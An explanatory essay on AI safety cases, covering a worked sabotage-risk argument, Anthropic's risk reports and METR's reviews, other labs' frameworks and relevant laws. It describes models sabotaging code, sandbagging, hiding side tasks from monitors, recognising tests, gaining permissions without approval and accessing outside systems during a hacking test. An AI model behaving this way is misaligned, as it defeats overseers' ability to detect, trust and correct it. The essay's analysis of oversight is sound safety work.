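A developer deciding whether to release a model has to rely on several kinds of incomplete evidence. A safety case combines them into a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic has published the fullest arguments of this kind, which rely mostly on how its models behave, on monitoring, and on the belief that the models can't yet reliably hide what they are doing. Interpretability has a supporting role that has grown since 2025, but there is no publicly known case in which it determined whether a model was released.

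### A small safety case

Suppose a developer wants a coding agent to work on its internal software for a year, in about 100,000 sessions, and will accept at most one serious act of sabotage that nobody catches. The developer argues that the agent will stay within this limit because it rarely attempts sabotage and checks stop nearly all of its attempts.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
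|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely attempts sabotage | No attempts in 3,000 audited sessions | The agent recognised the audit, or real work differs from the audited tasks |
| A monitor catches most attempts | A probe caught 90% of staged sabotage | Real sabotage looks different, or a model update has shifted the probe's scores |
| Code reviewers catch most of the rest | Reviewers found 90% of planted flaws | The reviewers and the probe miss the same cases |
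| Someone responds in time | Response times in drills | The harm is done before anyone reads the alarm |

By the 3/n rule, a clean audit of 3,000 independent sessions is compatible with a sabotage rate of up to 0.1%, or 100 attempts in the year. A probe that catches exactly 90% of them would miss ten, which is above the limit of one, so the evidence does not yet support the claim. If reviewers catch 90% of those ten, the one left just meets the limit. But if the reviewers and the probe tend to miss the same subtle flaws, as many as ten could get through.

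The probe result directly supports the second step of this argument. Audit findings from steering or a natural language autoencoder are usually used less directly, to answer the objection that the agent behaved well only because it recognised the test. Unless that objection is answered, the 0.1% limit applies to audited sessions and may not apply to real ones.

The developer also needs premises that testing the model cannot establish. Someone has to decide that one uncaught act a year is acceptable, and the agent's tools and permissions must stay roughly as they were when the developer collected the evidence.

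### Anthropic's 2025 pilot

Anthropic argued in its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. Bowman (2025) writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took six months of analysis and drew on information from hundreds of people.

The argument has three main claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. The first two claims concern limited capability and rest mostly on behavioural evidence. In one test, the model had to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, and whenever it reasoned in writing, it mentioned the side task. The third claim rests on a behavioural audit, monitoring and experience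 with earlier models.

Anthropic wrote that it had not used tools that read the model's internals "in any significant way", so removing that evidence would change nothing. It also wrote that it would have worried more about sandbagging, and hoped to rely more on evidence from internals, if it had not already deployed models with broadly similar designs and training. Internal evidence would then partly replace a track record, which is worth less after each large jump in capability.

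METR had access to an unredacted draft for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk. METR's questions also exposed a misunderstanding within Anthropic about training that probably discouraged the models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. This mattered because the second claim depends partly on that reasoning being informative. Anthropic says METR helped it make some changes to its practices sooner.

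### Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, kept a similar structure. It argued from expectations based on earlier models, from an alignment assessment, and from the model's inability to undermine that assessment. METR, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in some places.

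METR was more critical of a separate argument from the same month, that models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR said it would probably have disagreed with that rating on Anthropic's evidence alone, although it also pointed to later evidence. It doubted how far a survey could be trusted, and thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

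Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) called Claude Mythos Preview the company's best-aligned model. It still rated the risk, though very low, as higher than before because the model was more capable and worked with less supervision. The report considered six pathways to serious harm, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code, and rated the factors that make each one unlikely. Of the 21 ratings in its summary, 11 are "moderate", 10 are "weak" and none is higher. Interpretability appears in only one of these factors, as a tool that might improve in time to stop a model from secretly corrupting its successors' training data.

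Interpretability evidence carried more weight in defending the audit against the worry that the model could tell it was being tested. Anthropic's main answer was that it had also monitored the model during real internal use, where there was no test to recognise. Its second answer was that steering experiments had produced only modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic judged the two answers sufficient together, but acknowledged that it had no direct evidence that steering would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it thinks a situation is real. It had also not used steering in its most realistic audits.

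Anthropic did not say what rating it would have given without the steering results. The argument about ordinary internal work would probably still hold, since it rests mainly on monitored use. The argument about extreme or adversarial situations would weaken more, because such situations are rare in ordinary use and the developer must rely on audits to cover them.

Mythos Preview's history supports giving evidence from real use the most weight. Anthropic's evaluations did not reveal the model's most concerning early behaviour, which emerged when staff used it for complex work. Anthropic then added training tasks that penalise conduct such as gaining extra permissions without approval. It also admitted that it had not known how risky the model was when first deploying it internally. Real use can therefore provide very good evidence, but only after the developer has accepted some of the risk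 it wants to measure.

In the latest of four exercises with deliberately misaligned models, the audit missed a model that inserted flaws into code only after several sessions that shared a memory file. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour, which is a good reason to use both audits and monitoring.

One step in the monitoring argument is weaker than it looks. Anthropic argues that a model that attempted sabotage at all would probably do so more than once, giving monitors several chances to catch it. If the model has n opportunities and independently takes each with probability p, the chance of exactly one attempt is

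P(Y = 1) = n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance of exactly one attempt is highest when p = 1/n, and it approaches 1/e, or 37%, as n grows. Anthropic correctly concludes that "no attempts or at least two" is more likely than exactly one, but that includes the cases with no attempts. At this rate, the chance of at least one attempt is about 63%, so if a model makes any attempt, the chance that it makes only one is about 58% (0.37/0.63). At lower rates, attempts are less likely, but any that occur are even more likely to be the only one. A monitor may therefore have only one chance to catch a model more often than one would expect from Anthropic's argument.

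### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next report covers Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that only its staff use. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains, it breaks the risk down into three kinds of misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions or ordinary ethical standards. For each kind k, Anthropic considers the probability P that it occurs, the expected harm H if it does, and the share U of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent:

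R = Σₖ Pₖ·Hₖ·Uₖ

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, in certain contexts only | Low (rated together with harm) | Low (rated together with probability) | Low |

Much of this depends on the further claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which could let them intentionally undermine the tests and monitors that Anthropic relies on. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic itself says many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. If the models can't undermine the tests and monitors, the absence of warning signs is good evidence that nothing serious is wrong.

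Multiplying several low estimates can obscure their dependence on the same premise, and it gives little protection if that premise is wrong. Suppose the probability of pervasive misalignment is 1% and safeguards would fail to prevent 20% of the harm, which gives a product of 0.2%. If the model turned out to be good at hiding misalignment, both numbers would rise. At 10% and 80%, for example, the product would be 8%, or 40 times as high.

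Most of the evidence for the claim about covert capabilities is behavioural. In tests, the models are poor at reasoning without writing their steps down and at keeping secrets while they reason. But the April report had already recorded that Mythos Preview, when it wrote long reasoning, completed hidden side tasks undetected in about 3.8% of attempts, up from roughly zero for earlier models.

A model that is good at hiding might deliberately do badly on these tests. Mowshowitz thinks evidence from natural language autoencoders gives some reassurance about this. Interpretability is therefore more central to the argument than it was in April, because without it the claim would rest more heavily on the tests.

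*Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic intends to keep lines of argument that do not depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring in deployment. But Anthropic warns that models may understand their monitoring better than researchers believe, so the arguments from testing and monitoring are not fully independent.

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz explains that the individual claims still supported "very low", but Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them. Letting doubt about the premises change the conclusion is a sensible use of a safety case.

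### What outside readers objected to

Mowshowitz accepts the claim about covert capabilities for current models but rejects the claim that Anthropic's eight pathways are enough. A developer who answers eight dangers of its own choosing has shown little about dangers it did not foresee. He also points out that the trust that oversees Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

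Other objections concern what the argument leaves out. rud.is notes that offensive hacking has no chapter or formal rating, although it drove more of the report's changes than anything else. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy" and mentions that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's attacks during AISI's test.

Some risks also get more outside checking than others. *Review of the CB risk determination*, which examines the chemical and biological rating for Mythos 5.1, observes that Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final model to test for risks such as autonomy but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors' conversations ran for 11 months without biological-weapons filters. Outside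 assessors could be especially useful in this area because an assumption about its safeguards had already proved wrong.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the result. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI said that it now uses safety cases and reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use and again before release.

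OpenAI does not appear to have published a complete safety case, so outsiders can't check how much its argument depends on each kind of evidence, as they can to some extent with Anthropic's.

IT Brief UK reports one example of the kind of evidence OpenAI uses. OpenAI restored limited access to a model that had pursued misaligned actions during internal use. To test the revised safeguards, it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught far more of the actions than before, and OpenAI considered the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is evidence from monitoring, but like any replay it is weakened by hindsight, because it tests the safeguards on misbehavior that was already known.

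Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as updated in September 2025, calls for a safety case review before the external launch of a model that has reached a relevant critical capability level. Kramár and colleagues' work on misuse probes influenced Gemini's safeguards, but their paper does not connect the results to a release decision.

METR also tried a different kind of review in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An assessor that examines several companies can look for dangers that none of them listed, whereas a reviewer of one company's finished argument starts from the questions that company chose.

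### Releases that changed

The clearest case of a developer withholding a model on safety grounds is GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The reported problems, more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks, were both behavioural. OpenAI may also have examined the model's activations, but there is no public account of evidence from the model's internals influencing the decision.

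eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a hacking test.

Anthropic's Model 2 is a less useful example. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory models it trains but does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Its staff still use the model heavily for coding and other work. Not releasing a model therefore removes only some of the risk, and the developer still needs a safety case for internal use.

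### What the law asks for

Laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. They note that new legislation increasingly builds those frameworks into its reporting requirements. The strength of such a law therefore depends partly on what each company chose to promise.

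| Jurisdiction | Main requirements or powers | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published framework; incident reports within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Law from January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | Commission may evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines | Powers since August 2026 |

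The details about California and New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Those about Illinois's audits come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, and those about the EU's powers come from an August 2026 article in The Next Web.

None of these laws sets a detection rate that a safeguard must reach or requires a comparison of results with and without the safeguard. California's SB 53 comes fairly close to requiring evidence. It requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before deployment and how it uses outsiders to assess their effectiveness. A developer could meet this requirement by describing its process, even if its results were quite weak.

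The EU's AI Act goes further for the most capable general-purpose models by requiring developers to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Commission's own evaluations could also reveal that a safeguard fails. The value of Illinois's audits will depend on whether auditors test the safeguards or only check that the company followed its written procedures. Standards for such auditors are still developing, and OpenAI has backed California bills on auditor standards and independent safety assessments.

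OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies one process to both "catastrophic" risks under California's law and "systemic" risks under the EU's. It also covers some internal use where a model might circumvent oversight. Regulators who wanted evidence that a safeguard works could require OpenAI to report the safeguard's error rates on representative traffic as part of the same process.

### Should internal evidence count now?

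The best argument for relying on internal evidence now is that other evidence is getting weaker, as models increasingly recognise tests and some write down less of their reasoning. It is especially hard to show from behaviour that a model lacks covert capabilities, because a model that had them could hide them. Developers who wait for perfect interpretability tools may have little experience with the available ones when they face their most difficult decisions.

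The argument for treating interpretability results only as supporting evidence is that nobody knows how often audit tools miss faults that arise naturally. Results from planted faults vary widely with how researchers planted them, and two tools that examine a model's internals can disagree about the same model. If an audit finds no faults, the reason may as easily be a weak tool as a safe model.

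The answer can differ for good and bad results. Suppose a tool flags 60% of models with a dangerous hidden goal and 10% of models without one, and that before the audit the developer puts the chance of such a goal at 5%. A flag raises that chance to 24%:

0.60 × 0.05 / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.24

A clean result lowers it only to about 2.3%. With error rates like these, a flag would justify delaying a release to investigate, but a clean result would not justify removing any other safeguard. Because the real error rates are unknown, a developer should be especially reluctant to be reassured by a clean result.

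Probes used as monitors can carry more weight, because developers can measure their errors on labelled cases and compare the system with and without the probes. Developers can reasonably rely on such a probe now for the kind of misuse or misconduct they have tested it on, provided they retest it whenever the model or its traffic changes.
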